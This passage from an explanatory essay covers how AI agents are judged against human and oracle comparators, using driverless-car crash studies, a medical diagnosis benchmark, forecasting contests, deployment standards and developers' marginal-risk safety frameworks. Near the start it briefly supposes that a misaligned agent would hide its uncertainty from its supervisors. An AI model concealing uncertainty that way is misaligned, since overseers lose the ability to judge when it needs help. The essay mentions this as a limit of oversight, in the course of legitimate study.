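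Asking also depends on the agent's cooperation. Plaut concedes that a misaligned agent would probably hide its uncertainty, and presents asking as part of training an agent to behave well, not as a way to catch one that doesn't. Asking is also limited by how many agents each supervisor has to oversee. Plaut thinks developers shouldn't use agents for high-stakes work unless someone can at least partly supervise them, but expects commercial pressure to lead some developers to do it anyway.

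### Learning without a mentor

*Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) removes the mentor and lets the agent decline to act. Declining is always safe, but the agent earns and learns nothing from it. A safe option isn't enough by itself, since the agent with two buttons could always wait and that didn't help. The paper therefore also assumes that the agent's existing policy works in familiar situations and that its reward falls only gradually as situations become less familiar.

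Suppose acting earns 1 in the most familiar situation, and the reward can fall by at most 2 for each unit of distance from it. At a distance of 0.6, the worst possible reward is −0.2, a small enough loss for the agent to try acting there. At a distance of 3, the reward could be −5, so the agent does not act. It explores only within a limited distance, which is larger when a longer horizon gives it more time to recover small losses. It stops acting in any region where the results are bad.

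Here the comparator can again be the best possible policy, and the agent's regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds. The proof assumes that each situation arrives independently of the agent's earlier actions. A mistake can therefore cause an extremely large loss, but it can't prevent the agent from earning rewards later, so the theorem doesn't cover the two-button example.

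## Judging an agent's record against people

A mentor can serve as the comparator while an agent is learning. Once the agent has been working for a while, its overseers have a record of its actions and will want to know whether people would have done better. "People" can mean many different comparators, so an auditor has to choose one before looking at the scores.

The auditor first decides whom to ask. For the farm's agent, the candidates include the farmer whose job it took over, a typical farmer in the district, and the best agronomist in the country. If the farm wants to know whether the agent was worth buying, the comparison with the farmer it replaced matters most. Falling short of the agronomist shows only that the agent could have done better.

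The comparison also depends on what information and time those people get. Suppose the agent has soil sensors and the farmer doesn't. Comparing the agent with the farmer's usual work shows what the farm gains from the agent and the sensors together, but not whether the agent decides better, because the farmer might do just as well with the same readings. To find that out, the auditor needs a second group of farmers who get the readings too. This second comparison may show that the farm should have bought only the sensors. Experts who get ten minutes for a problem that would normally take them an afternoon are a weak comparator, however well qualified they are.

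The auditor then has to choose the cases. An agent that asks for help when a case is hard leaves its human colleagues with the hard cases. Suppose an insurer's agent and its staff sort claims with these results:

| | Errors on routine claims | Errors on hard claims | Share of its claims that are hard | Errors overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | 4% | 30% | 10% | 6.6% |
| Staff | 3% | 25% | 80% | 20.6% |

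The staff are better at both kinds of claim, yet their overall error rate is three times the agent's. The insurer can avoid this by giving the staff and the agent the same random sample of claims.

That leaves the judge, who may or may not know how each case turned out.

### Judges who know the outcome

Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, described a 55-year-old man with chest pain who could have a bypass operation. The operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. His physician decides to go ahead. Twenty students rated this decision on a scale from 3 (clearly correct) to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable). Their average rating was 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died, although the physician knew the same things and made the same choice in both versions.

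Baron and Hershey asked the last eight students whether outcomes should count when judging a decision. Seven said no and one was unsure, but those seven had still given significantly higher ratings to the decisions that worked out. Four of the eight said they had ignored the outcomes, though all four had rated the successes higher.

In another experiment, 40 people rated a man's choice between a certain $200 and an 80% chance of $300, this time on a scale from 30 to −30. They also learned what the option he turned down would have paid, which is enough to compute his regret against an oracle:

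| Choice | What he got | What the other option would have paid | Regret | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The gamble | $300 | $200 | $0 | 7.5 |
| The gamble | $0 | $200 | $200 | −6.5 |
| The certain $200 | $200 | $0 | $0 | 15.1 |
| The certain $200 | $200 | $300 | $100 | 9.3 |

In the last two rows, the man makes the same choice and goes home with the same $200. Only the prize he never played for changes, yet the ratings differ by almost 6 points. The raters meant to judge the quality of a decision under uncertainty, but they drifted towards comparing it with what an omniscient oracle would have done.

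These groups were small, and each person saw both versions of a story. Many people remembered their earlier rating and repeated it, which probably made the bias look smaller. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023) reran the first experiment with 692 people, none of whom rated both versions, and again found that outcomes affect the ratings.

Baron and Hershey stated all the probabilities to rule out a separate error, hindsight bias, in which people who know an outcome overestimate how likely it looked beforehand. A real auditor could make both errors after a dry year, thinking that anyone could have seen the drought coming and blaming the agent more harshly for the failed crop than the odds justify.

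Judging an agent by outcomes is usually too lenient, at least when disasters are rare. If an agent takes a risk that ends in disaster one time in a hundred, its record shows a success the other ninety-nine times.

Outcomes can still be useful evidence. Baron and Hershey point out that when a judge doesn't know what the decision-maker knew, a bad result is some reason to suspect a bad decision. Results also help people estimate the odds for next time. But if an AI agent keeps a full log of the evidence it had when it acted, the judge can read the log and has much less need to infer the quality of the decision from its result.

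Outcome bias can also get into a test set. *Evaluating AI Decisions Under Uncertainty* (Helzner, 2026) gives the example of an AI agent that decides whether a new insurance claim needs a specialist. If a claim it treated as routine later becomes expensive, a reviewer may label the decision wrong, even if nothing in the file suggested trouble at the time. Scores based on such labels mix skill with luck, however carefully the insurer calculates them.

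Helzner therefore suggests also checking whether decisions respond sensibly to the odds and the stakes, which can be done without knowing the outcomes. An auditor could raise the risk of death in the heart case from 8% to 40% and see whether the agent still recommends surgery. Physicians can take the same test. But it doesn't show whether anyone's estimates are accurate, because an agent could respond sensibly to odds it has badly misjudged.

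When an auditor wants people's opinion of a decision, the simplest protection is to hide the outcome from them. Asking them to ignore it isn't enough, since the students already thought they should. The farm's auditor could send reviewers the evidence and the agent's choice of crop but leave out the harvest. Better still, the auditor could ask the farmers at planting time what they would plant, and write down their answers before anyone knows the weather.

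### A driver who never looks away

Nobody can ask drivers in advance how they would handle an unexpected crash. Waymo, an American company that operates driverless taxis, instead compares its cars with a simulated driver. It calls this model NIEON, for a "non-impaired" driver with "eyes on the conflict". A conflict is a situation likely to end in a collision unless someone takes evasive action. The model represents when a sober driver already looking at the danger would respond and how they would try to avoid it.

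Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2026) tested Waymo's software against this model in *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*. They reconstructed fatal crashes from ten years of human driving in the part of Chandler, Arizona, where Waymo operated. They then selected 16 conflicts in which the Waymo car would have had to respond to someone else's sudden action, excluding cases where another vehicle hit it from behind.

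In simulation, the Waymo car prevented 12 of the 16 collisions and NIEON prevented 10. NIEON made another 5 less severe and failed to improve 1. The Waymo car removed 93% of the risk of serious injury, while NIEON removed 84%. With only 16 cases, the difference between 12 and 10 means little on its own. The car also had a lower injury risk than NIEON in every case, which is more impressive.

The drivers in those crashes would have been a useless comparator. The records include only fatal crashes, so those drivers fail every case by selection, and drivers who escaped similar conflicts are missing. A model of an attentive driver avoids this problem. It is also a harder comparator than the average motorist, because a driver who is always this attentive "does not exist in the human population", as Scanlon and colleagues note.

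Waymo uses such a driver model in testing as well as research. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, 2026) describes a large set of simulated conflicts in which the model helps set the standard the software has to meet.

But in each simulation, NIEON starts with the Waymo car's own speed and position. Scanlon and colleagues did this deliberately, because they distinguish staying out of conflicts from escaping them and wanted to measure only the escape. The model is therefore like the comparator that takes over a field after the agent has salted it. If the car enters a dangerous spot too fast, the model starts there at the same speed, so the comparison can't show that the approach was a mistake.

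### The collision in Santa Monica

At about 8:30 in the morning on 23 January 2026, an empty Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. She had minor injuries and didn't need an ambulance. The National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), draws on video from the school and the car.

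The Waymo car had just dropped off a passenger in front of the school and turned onto 24th Street. Five vehicles were queuing in the opposite lane. The girl got out of the fifth, went round the front and hurried across the road behind a large SUV. The Waymo car was travelling at 17 mph. The speed limit there was 25 mph, but a 15 mph zone had ended about 40 feet earlier, a distance a car covers in 1.6 seconds at 17 mph.

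Waymo said that its car had braked to less than 6 mph before it hit her. Axios' *Robot vs. human* (2026) reports that, according to the company's modelling, a "fully attentive human driver" in the same situation would have hit her at about 14 mph. Waymo attributed this figure to its peer-reviewed model in a statement quoted by Education Week (2026). The description fits NIEON, which would have started at 17 mph, the same speed as the car.

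The car did very well against that comparator, since a car at 14 mph carries more than five times the kinetic energy of one at 6 mph. But Philip Koopman, an expert on autonomous vehicle safety, told Axios that a careful, competent driver would never have needed the panic stop, because they would have adjusted to the chaos of the school drop-off or taken another route.

Some rough arithmetic shows how much the approach could matter. A car that brakes steadily loses the same amount of speed squared over every metre. The Waymo car went from 17² = 289 to less than 6² = 36, so it lost at least 253. The modelled human went from 289 to 14² = 196, a loss of 93. Now suppose that the girl had appeared at the same distance ahead of a slower car, and that its driver had braked just as hard over the same stretch of road:

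| Driver | Speed on approach | Speed at impact |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo car, by its own account | 17 mph | Under 6 mph |
| Waymo's modelled human | 17 mph | About 14 mph |
| The Waymo car's braking, from a slower approach | 15 mph | Stops in time |
| The modelled human's braking, from a slower approach | 10 mph | About 3 mph |

The last two rows are approximate and probably overstate the impact speed, because a slower car also covers less ground before its driver reacts. The Waymo car hit the girl at about 8 mph less than the modelled human would have. But if these rows are roughly right, a person with ordinary reactions who passed the queue at 10 mph would have hit her more gently still, if at all.

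If the comparator is set to the car's speed, the car gets no credit for caution either. If the Waymo car had passed the queue at 8 mph, the modelled human would have too, and both would have stopped in time. The comparison would then have shown no advantage for the car, even though it had driven more safely.

Koopman's objection seems right as a criticism of the 14 mph figure, but it doesn't establish how slowly a careful driver would have gone. He gave his opinion knowing that a child had been hit, and Baron and Hershey's students judged more harshly when they knew of a bad outcome. It would be fairer to measure how fast people drive past that school at half past eight on other mornings. An investigator could also show experienced drivers the footage up to the moment before the girl appeared, mixed in with footage of uneventful mornings, and ask what speed they would choose.

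What a driver could have noticed beforehand also matters. Missy Cummings, a former safety adviser to the federal road safety regulator, NHTSA, asked Waymo to release its video for this reason. When NHTSA (2026) opened its investigation on 28 January, it described a child who ran out from behind a double-parked SUV, with other children and a crossing guard nearby. The NTSB later said she had climbed out of a car in a queue. A queue of cars outside a school at drop-off time is itself a warning that children may get out.

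NHTSA is investigating whether the car exercised "appropriate caution" so close to a school, and plans to examine how Waymo's software is meant to behave around school zones. That question concerns the part of the drive that NIEON leaves out. The NTSB had not determined a probable cause in its March account and still listed the crash as under investigation in September 2026.

### Choosing when the simulated driver takes over

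An evaluator could start the comparison with a human driver when the girl steps out, when the car turns onto 24th Street, or when it chooses its route. An earlier start tests more of the agent's driving but requires more guesses about what a person would have done. A driver on another route would not have met this girl, but might have met a different child on a busier road. For a single crash, the turn onto 24th Street seems a reasonable starting point, because the driver can see the queue and still has time to slow down. Choices of route are easier to judge over thousands of trips, by comparing how often people and cars get into conflicts at all.

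Waymo's newer model, the Reference Driver (ReD), introduced in 2026, could make an earlier start possible. *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, 2026) describes the research behind it, which Waymo carried out with Delft University of Technology. The theory is that drivers act to minimize surprise. While NIEON mainly represents when a person would react, ReD keeps updating its estimates of what other road users intend and chooses whether to brake, swerve or do both. According to Waymo, it can also represent a driver who anticipates a risk and avoids the conflict.

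This ability would answer much of Koopman's criticism, provided Waymo uses it. If a simulation starts when the child steps out, even a model that anticipates danger starts at whatever speed the car was already going. How much it means for a car to outperform ReD therefore depends on when the simulated driver took over.

Waymo also helped to build the simulated driver that its cars are compared with, and giving that driver a slightly slower reaction would make the cars look better. The company has released the research code under a licence that permits academic benchmarking, so outside researchers can check this. They could start a simulated driver at the stop sign outside the school and see how fast it passes the queue.

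### Doctors with and without references

In medicine, researchers can give people and machines the same cases. Microsoft did this with MAI-DxO, a system in which a language model plays a panel of five doctors with different jobs, such as choosing tests or arguing against the leading diagnosis. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) describes the test, which was built from 304 difficult cases in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The doctor or AI starts with a few sentences about a patient, asks questions, orders tests, and then commits to one diagnosis. A second language model holds the case file and reveals a finding only when the doctor or AI asks for it.

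The 2025 version reported a single score of 20% for its physicians, who had a median of 12 years' experience. There were 21 of them, from the United States and Britain, according to The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far*. Microsoft published a new version in *Science* on 22 October 2026, which separates physicians who could consult textbooks and online references from those who could not. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) gives the new scores:

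| Comparison | Physicians | MAI-DxO | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025, very hard cases | 20% | 80% | 60 points |
| 2026, very hard cases, physicians without references | 22% | 83% | 61 points |
| 2026, very hard cases, physicians with references | 36% | 83% | 47 points |
| 2026, more typical emergency cases | 47% | 80% | 33 points |

The physicians' score in 2025 was about the same as the new score without references. Letting physicians look things up raised their score by 14 points, to 36%, and reduced the AI's advantage from nearly four times their accuracy to 2.3 times. Doctors can look things up at work, so 36% is the better comparator for most purposes. The lower score is more useful for measuring how much medicine physicians know from memory.

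The choice of cases matters as much as the choice of reference. On the emergency cases, the AI's score barely changed, but its lead fell to 33 points because the physicians did much better. A hospital that mostly sees ordinary patients should expect results closer to these.

Published cases also create a problem because a physician with a search engine could find the original article and its diagnosis, and a language model may have been trained on it. An evaluator who allows physicians to use references has to block access to the article. To reduce the risk that the models had already seen the cases, Nori and colleagues held out the 56 most recent ones for testing, since many of them were published after the models' training had ended.

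Higher spending doesn't explain much of the AI's lead here, although a system that orders every possible test will find more diseases. In the 2025 version, the physicians spent an average of $2,963 per case on visits and tests, while MAI-DxO reached 79.9% accuracy for $2,397. It reached 85.5% when it spent $7,184. OpenAI's o3 model, working without the panel, spent $7,850 and scored 78.6%.

The most serious limitation is that Microsoft compared its system with individual physicians, not with the specialist teams to which a hospital would normally send cases this hard. The study provides strong evidence that the AI diagnoses such cases better than a generalist working alone, even one with references, but it doesn't show that a patient would do better with the AI than with the team who would otherwise have treated them.

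The simulations also stop at the diagnosis, so they can't show whether anyone would have recovered. Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston that will at least use real patients instead of written cases. The patients will talk to MAI-DxO, and physicians will evaluate them independently.

### Scoring forecasts against other forecasts

A difficult medical case usually has a diagnosis that someone could have reached with the right tests. Many future events have no answer that anyone could reach in advance, so even a perfect forecaster will often look wrong.

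Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening. One common way to score a forecast is by its squared error, with 1 for an event that happens and 0 for one that doesn't. A forecaster who gives the correct probability of 0.7 expects an error of

0.7 × (1 − 0.7)² + 0.3 × (0 − 0.7)² = 0.063 + 0.147 = 0.21.

One who says 60% expects

0.7 × (1 − 0.6)² + 0.3 × (0 − 0.6)² = 0.112 + 0.108 = 0.22.

An oracle would have an error of zero, so these two forecasters look almost equally bad when measured against one. Of the second forecaster's 0.22, only 0.01 is avoidable regret, and the other 0.21 comes from the event's unpredictability.

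The size of that unavoidable part of the error depends on the question. A perfect forecaster expects an error of 0.0475 on events with a 95% chance and 0.21 on events with a 70% chance. Someone who averages 0.10 on the 95% events is therefore forecasting worse than someone who averages 0.21 on the 70% events, despite having a lower average error.

Contests avoid this problem by having everyone answer the same questions and scoring them against each other. Subtracting 0.21 from 0.22 leaves the 0.01 that separates the two forecasters, and nobody has to know that the true chance was 70%. But the subtraction can't reveal an error that both of them make, so if everyone says 60%, they all tie.

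Even then, the worse forecaster gets the better score by luck whenever the event doesn't happen, which is 30% of the time. The two would need to forecast about 340 independent events like this one before the average gap between their scores was twice its standard error. If they answered different questions of the same kind, each would need about 1,700.

Metaculus, a forecasting website, regularly compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI bots. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that the professionals won the summer round by 0.26 points per question on the site's head-to-head scale. That difference is too small to show which team was better, since two equally good teams would end up at least this far apart about 94% of the time.

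| Round | Bots' score against the professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The bots have clearly caught up a great deal since 2025, but the small change between spring and summer could easily be chance.

The same forecasts support different verdicts if we compare individuals. Four of the ten professionals beat every bot, so someone who could hire one of those four would have had better forecasts than any single bot offered. Professionals took six of the top ten places, down from nine in the spring. The choice of bots also affects the verdict. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, which would have looked like a comfortable human win.

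Comparing agents with another group of people gives a different result again. The Metaculus Cup is open to anyone, human or machine. De Neufville (2026) reported in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that in August a bot was in first place and AI agents held five of the top ten places. AFP reported in October that AI systems had finished first and second. De Neufville had written a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters, but now thinks they are close.

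### Running a human baseline

A human baseline is a measurement of how well people do at the agent's task. Evaluators often put most of their effort into measuring the agent, but mistakes in measuring people affect the comparison just as much.

1. **Fix the comparison in advance.** Write down who will take part, what they may use, how long they have and how their answers will be scored, before anyone sees the agent's results. Otherwise it is tempting to keep adding or removing references until the gap looks right.
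2. **Stop the record at the decision.** Build each case from what the agent had available when it acted, and remove everything that arrived later. If the agent chose what to look up, let the people choose too. Handing them only what the agent found would make them inherit its search, just as NIEON inherits the car's speed.
3. **Try out the test on a few people.** In early trials of the Microsoft test, the model that held the case file answered "Not Available" when someone asked for a test that the published case didn't mention. This gave away which tests were beside the point. Nori and colleagues changed it to produce realistic results instead, and then had physicians review 508 of its answers. The reviewers flagged eight as possible problems and agreed that none of them had revealed the diagnosis.
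4. **Check the grader on both kinds of answer.** Microsoft used a language model to mark the diagnoses, and its physicians marked 56 from the AI and 56 from people to check it. Agreement was strong for both, though better for the human answers (0.87 against 0.70, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). In four of the five disagreements, the physicians thought the automatic grader had been too strict. A grader that was much stricter with one side could create a gap by itself.
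5. **Recruit enough people as well as enough cases.** Suppose doctors' true accuracy typically varies by 10 percentage points from one doctor to another. With five doctors, the average has a standard error of about 4.5 points from the choice of doctors alone, and giving each of them a thousand cases wouldn't reduce it. With 21 doctors it falls to about 2.2.
6. **Pick the best performers on separate cases.** If an evaluator wants to compare the ten best bots with the ten best people, neither group should earn its place on the questions that decide the comparison. Some of the top scorers on any set of questions were merely lucky, and their luck would count again in the final score.
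7. **Report the spread.** An agent that beats the average doctor by 5 points may still do worse than a third of them. Patients of those doctors would lose by the switch, and an average hides this.

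## Setting the standard for deployment

Once an auditor has measured how often people fail at a task, someone has to decide which people an agent must match before it may do the task alone.

Suppose an AI system that causes 8 serious failures per million decisions could take over from human operators. Average operators cause 10 and careful ones cause 6. An oracle would still cause 1, because sometimes every option ends badly.

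| Pass mark | Failures per million | System's extra failures | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average operator | 10 | −2 | Pass |
| Careful operator | 6 | 2 | Fail |
| Oracle | 1 | 7 | Hopeless |

Someone who cares about total harm would defend the first bar. If the operators make 100 million decisions a year, handing them all to the system prevents 200 serious failures a year.

But that saving depends on which operators the system replaces. Suppose careful operators make 80% of the decisions, and tired or careless ones, who cause 26 failures per million, make the rest. The average is then 10 (0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 26). A company that replaced only its careful staff with a system that had passed would raise its overall rate to 11.6 (0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 26).

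The careful operator is the natural bar for anyone who considers what victims are owed. If a careful operator would have avoided an injury, it isn't much of an answer to tell the injured person that the system does better than a mixture of good and exhausted operators. This bar is also practical because nobody has to predict whom the system will replace. A system that causes 6 failures per million does no harm on average if it replaces a careful operator, and it helps if it replaces a careless one.

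Even the best policy with the same information as the agent might fail to match the oracle, so hardly anyone would defend the oracle as a pass mark. It makes more sense as a long-term goal for standards to move toward. ETSC, a European road safety group, for example, wants the minimum standard for automated vehicles to become stricter over time, to help the European Union reach its goal of zero road deaths by 2050.

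### Three drivers for British roads

Britain has debated almost the same standards for self-driving cars. The UK government's *Automated vehicles* (2026), a consultation opened in June, reports that the country's law reform bodies proposed three: a competent and careful driver, a driver who never causes an accident through their own fault, and the average driver. All respondents agreed that the cars should be safer than human drivers in general, but disagreed about which standard to use.

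The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires self-driving cars to be at least as safe as careful and competent drivers, and roads to be safer with them than without them. The government now proposes to set the standard at the level of a careful and competent driver, and no higher. Some respondents called this unambitious for a machine that never gets tired or drunk. The government replies that nobody has defined or measured a driver who is better than careful and competent, and that a stricter British rule would delay cars that might save lives.

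It is also unclear what "careful driver" means, as Csuvar, Houghton and colleagues note in *Statement of safety principles public perceptions research*, a study for the transport department. Members of the public in the study described careful driving in terms of visible behaviour, such as anticipating hazards, rather than crash rates. The government's draft does the same. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a more concrete definition: a driver good enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners.

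### The rules adopted in June 2026

On 24 June 2026, the UN's forum for vehicle standards adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving. The rules have two versions because countries belong to two different treaties. According to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), the United States and other members of one treaty are expected to start writing some or all of the rules into national law, or explain why they can't. The version for the other treaty, draft UN Regulation No. 185, isn't in force yet. It takes effect unless more than a fifth of the member countries object within six months of 30 July 2026, according to a United Nations notice (2026).

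As the UK government notes, the regulation requires the car to be at least as safe as a "competent and careful human driver" and to pose no unreasonable risk. To get approval, a manufacturer has to submit a safety case, a structured argument made up of claims and the evidence for them. One claim might be that the car, at any speed it is allowed to drive near a school, will stop for a child who steps out from behind a parked van.

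According to Sidley's *A new global milestone for autonomous vehicles* (2026), a law firm's account of the draft, the safety case must show that the manufacturer has defined its safety objectives, found and dealt with the hazards, and tested the system enough for the conditions in which it will drive. After approval, the manufacturer must monitor the cars, investigate and report safety-related events, and update its list of hazards with what it learns. Gardner's *UN automated driving regulation* (2026) adds that the evidence must combine simulation, track tests and driving on real roads, because no single kind of test is enough.

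The rules set no fixed crash rate to beat. According to session reports reproduced in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026), a co-chair of the drafting group said the rules rely more on the safety case, the company's safety management and later monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests.

The manufacturer largely decides what a careful driver would do. Proposed guidance, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, calls the careful driver a "technology-neutral comparator" and asks manufacturers to explain how they apply it. They may use a simulated reference driver, as Waymo does, a list of behaviours, or both. The guidance doesn't presume that any approach is better.

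A regulation that covers motorways, school streets and snow has to allow some flexibility. But because each company chooses the careful driver used as the comparator for its car, two cars could pass against quite different standards. An approval authority could reduce this problem by asking for the comparator before the test results, and by also scoring the car against a second comparator.

### A careful driver in numbers

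The United Nations' earlier *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets numerical reaction times for the careful driver. It covers cars that keep themselves in lane on motorways and similar roads, at up to 130 km/h. It bans collisions that are "reasonably foreseeable and preventable", and it defines unreasonable risk as more risk than "a competently and carefully driven manual vehicle" would pose. Under that definition, a car is safe enough if it poses no more risk than this one comparator.

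An annex describes a simulated driver who can only brake. If a car is travelling at 60 km/h and a car in the next lane, doing 40 km/h, starts to move in front of it, the gap closes at 20 km/h, or 5.6 metres per second. Timing starts when the other car has drifted more than 0.375 metres from the centre of its lane.

| What the simulated driver does | Time | Gap used up |
|---|---|---|
| Recognises the risk | 0.4 s | 2.2 m |
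| Gets ready to brake | 0.75 s | 4.2 m |
| Builds up to full braking (0.774 g) | 0.6 s | 2.9 m |
| Brakes fully until the speeds match | 0.4 s | 0.7 m |
| Total | 2.2 s | 10.0 m |

If the gap was 12 metres when timing began, the simulated driver avoids the crash, so it counts as preventable and the automated car must avoid it too. At 8 metres, the crash counts as unpreventable. A driver who took half a second longer to react would need nearly 13 metres, so the 12-metre crash would then count as unpreventable. An oracle would have slowed down before the other car moved, so hardly any crash of this kind would count as unpreventable if the oracle were the standard.

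The annex also offers a second simulated driver, who anticipates trouble and starts braking gently. Authorities may use either driver as guidance, although the two can classify the same near miss differently. The main text adds a direct test for cars that cut in. In this example, the automated car must avoid a collision if the gap is more than about 4.5 metres when the other car's wheel is 0.3 metres over the lane line, provided that the other car's sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds.

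The human standard is only a minimum. The drafters expected automated cars to avoid some crashes that a person couldn't, and the regulation requires a car to avoid any collision it safely can. The regulation also covers how the car approaches a dangerous situation. Comparing the car with simulated drivers doesn't test this, because they start at the car's own speed. At 60 km/h, for example, a passenger car has to stay at least 26.7 metres behind the vehicle in front.

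This method works because motorway driving has few kinds of sudden conflict. The annex covers three: a car that cuts in, a car that leaves the lane and reveals something stationary, and a car ahead that brakes hard. Such a table would be much harder to write for everything that happens outside a school.

### How many clean trials are enough

Even after a standard is chosen, it is hard to tell whether a system meets it, because serious failures are rare and a system that falls short can look perfect for a long time.

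If a system's true failure rate is *p*, the chance that it completes *n* trials with no failures is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is very close to *e*^(−*pn*) when *p* is small. That chance drops to 5% when *pn* is about 3. So if a system completes *n* trials with no failures, its failure rate is below 3/*n* with 95% confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

Applied to the three pass marks, it gives the number of decisions a system would have to make without a single serious failure:

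| Pass mark | Clean decisions needed | Chance that a system with 8 failures per million manages it |
|---|---|---|
| Average operator (10) | 300,000 | 9% |
| Careful operator (6) | 500,000 | 2% |
| Oracle (1) | 3,000,000 | Practically zero |

In the first row, the system is better than the average operator, yet it would fail this test 91% of the time. A fairer test allows some failures and uses a longer record. The test would need to cover about 14 million decisions to have an 80% chance of showing, at the same level of confidence, that the system is better than average. The system would cause around 115 serious failures over those decisions.

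About 1.2 people died for every 100 million miles driven on American roads in 2024. By the rule of three, a fleet would have to drive 250 million miles without a death to show that its death rate is no higher. A thousand cars each driving 200 miles a day would take more than three years to do this, and the developer would probably change the software many times before the cars finished. Even a fleet twice as safe as the average driver would have only a 22% chance of driving those miles without a death.

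A stricter standard would increase the distance. If careful drivers caused 40% fewer deaths than average ones, as in the example with the operators, using them as the standard would raise it to about 420 million miles.

The UK government cites Waymo's results to January 2025, which cover 56.7 million driverless miles. Even with no deaths, that distance could only show that the death rate was below about 5.3 per 100 million miles, a limit more than four times the American average. Crashes with serious injuries are common enough to be informative much sooner, and Waymo reported 85% fewer of them than human drivers would have had. For example, if human drivers would have had 13 such crashes over the same distance and the fleet had 2, a fleet no better than those drivers would have 2 or fewer only about once in 4,500 tries.

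Insurance claims are even more common. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo's cars had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than the overall driving population.

These results are impressive, and I think they show that this fleet is safer than the average driver in the places it has been driving. They are weaker evidence about deaths, which might not fall in proportion to injuries. They also compare the cars mainly with drivers in general, while the British proposal and the UN rules both use careful drivers as the standard. techUK, a British industry body, argues that comparisons with ordinary crash statistics will be largely ineffective until automated cars are as widespread as human drivers. That seems too strong for a city where a fleet has already driven tens of millions of miles, but fair for a city it has just entered.

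### What waiting costs

While a regulator waits for better evidence or a better system, people keep doing the job. In 2017, Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND tried to estimate the harm from such a delay in *The Enemy of Good*. They compared allowing automated cars on the road once they were 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer. Since nobody knew how quickly the cars would spread or improve, they ran the comparison across many possible futures. Over the long run, waiting didn't save lives in any of them, and in some it led to more than half a million additional deaths.

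Suppose a system with 8 failures per million is ready now, and one with 4 will be ready in three years whether or not the first is deployed. Using the first system instead of the human operators for those three years would prevent 600 serious failures.

Waiting can still be the right choice if an early release delays the better system, which would prevent 600 failures a year once deployed. If a scandal over the first system led to a ban that kept the better one out of use for more than a year, the early release would have done more harm than good. The argument for releasing early also assumes that society can recover from the early failures, which is reasonable for car crashes but not for irreversible disasters.

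By January 2025, Waymo's fleet was already more than 75% better than human drivers on serious injuries, so it mostly no longer faces RAND's choice between deploying a car that is only 10% better and waiting a long time for a much safer one. Other companies may still face that choice, since, as the UK government notes, the results come from a single operator.

### Adding risk to what?

For the most capable general-purpose AI models, the worst outcomes are events like an engineered pandemic, so no regulator can wait for the equivalent of 250 million miles of experience. Instead, developers have written their own safety frameworks, which describe the dangerous capabilities they test for and the safeguards they will apply. Many of these frameworks consider marginal risk, meaning the risk a model adds to a baseline.

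Suppose people would carry out 10 serious cyberattacks a year without any AI, and 14 with the AI tools already available. A developer's competitor then releases a capable model with weak safeguards, and the number rises to 19. The developer is about to release a similar model, which would raise it to 20.

| Baseline | Attacks a year without the new model | Attacks the new model adds |
|---|---|---|
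| No AI | 10 | 10 |
| Tools available before the competitor's release | 14 | 6 |
| The competitor's released model | 19 | 1 |

The world ends up with 20 attacks in every row. The first row also counts the effects of everyone else's AI against the new model. A developer who wants to release the model will prefer the last row.

Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI, examined the thirteen frameworks that existed in October 2025. At least six contained some version of the third baseline, though often a vague one:

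- Anthropic might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent measures.
- OpenAI could adjust its safeguards if another developer released a highly capable system without comparable ones.
- Google DeepMind could relax its security if a model was not meaningfully more capable than public models with weaker security.
- Meta counted a model as critical only if a catastrophic scenario would not occur without that particular model.
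- Microsoft and Amazon considered how much a model adds to the tools already available, which might include other companies' models.

Companies often revise these frameworks. Between February and September 2025, for instance, Google DeepMind removed a passage that made its precautions depend on those of other developers. Anyone relying on a framework should therefore check which version is in force.

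Suppose two developers have equally dangerous models, and either would be enough for a terrorist to build a weapon. If one model didn't exist, the terrorist could use the other. Read literally, Meta's test therefore clears both, although the attack would be impossible if neither existed. Williams and colleagues make a similar point about a worker who falls ill after working in five asbestos mines, any two of which would have been enough to cause the disease. Each mine's owner can argue that the worker would have fallen ill anyway, but some courts would hold all the owners liable.

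### The developers' case

There are reasonable arguments for the competitor baseline. If anyone can already download a model that helps with cyberattacks, a second developer who blocks the same requests may inconvenience honest customers without stopping any attacks. Anthropic's framework describes the added risk in such a case as small, and OpenAI's notes that the other model limits how much OpenAI's own safeguards can achieve. Safeguards also take time and money, so a developer who keeps them may lose business to one who doesn't. Marginal risk is also usually easier to measure than total risk, because catastrophes happen too rarely to give a reliable count.

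But the argument works only if the developer knows that the other model is as capable and that its safeguards are weaker. Williams and colleagues doubt that companies can establish either. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it hadn't yet determined whether its own model had crossed the relevant threshold, and it knows far less about other companies' models.

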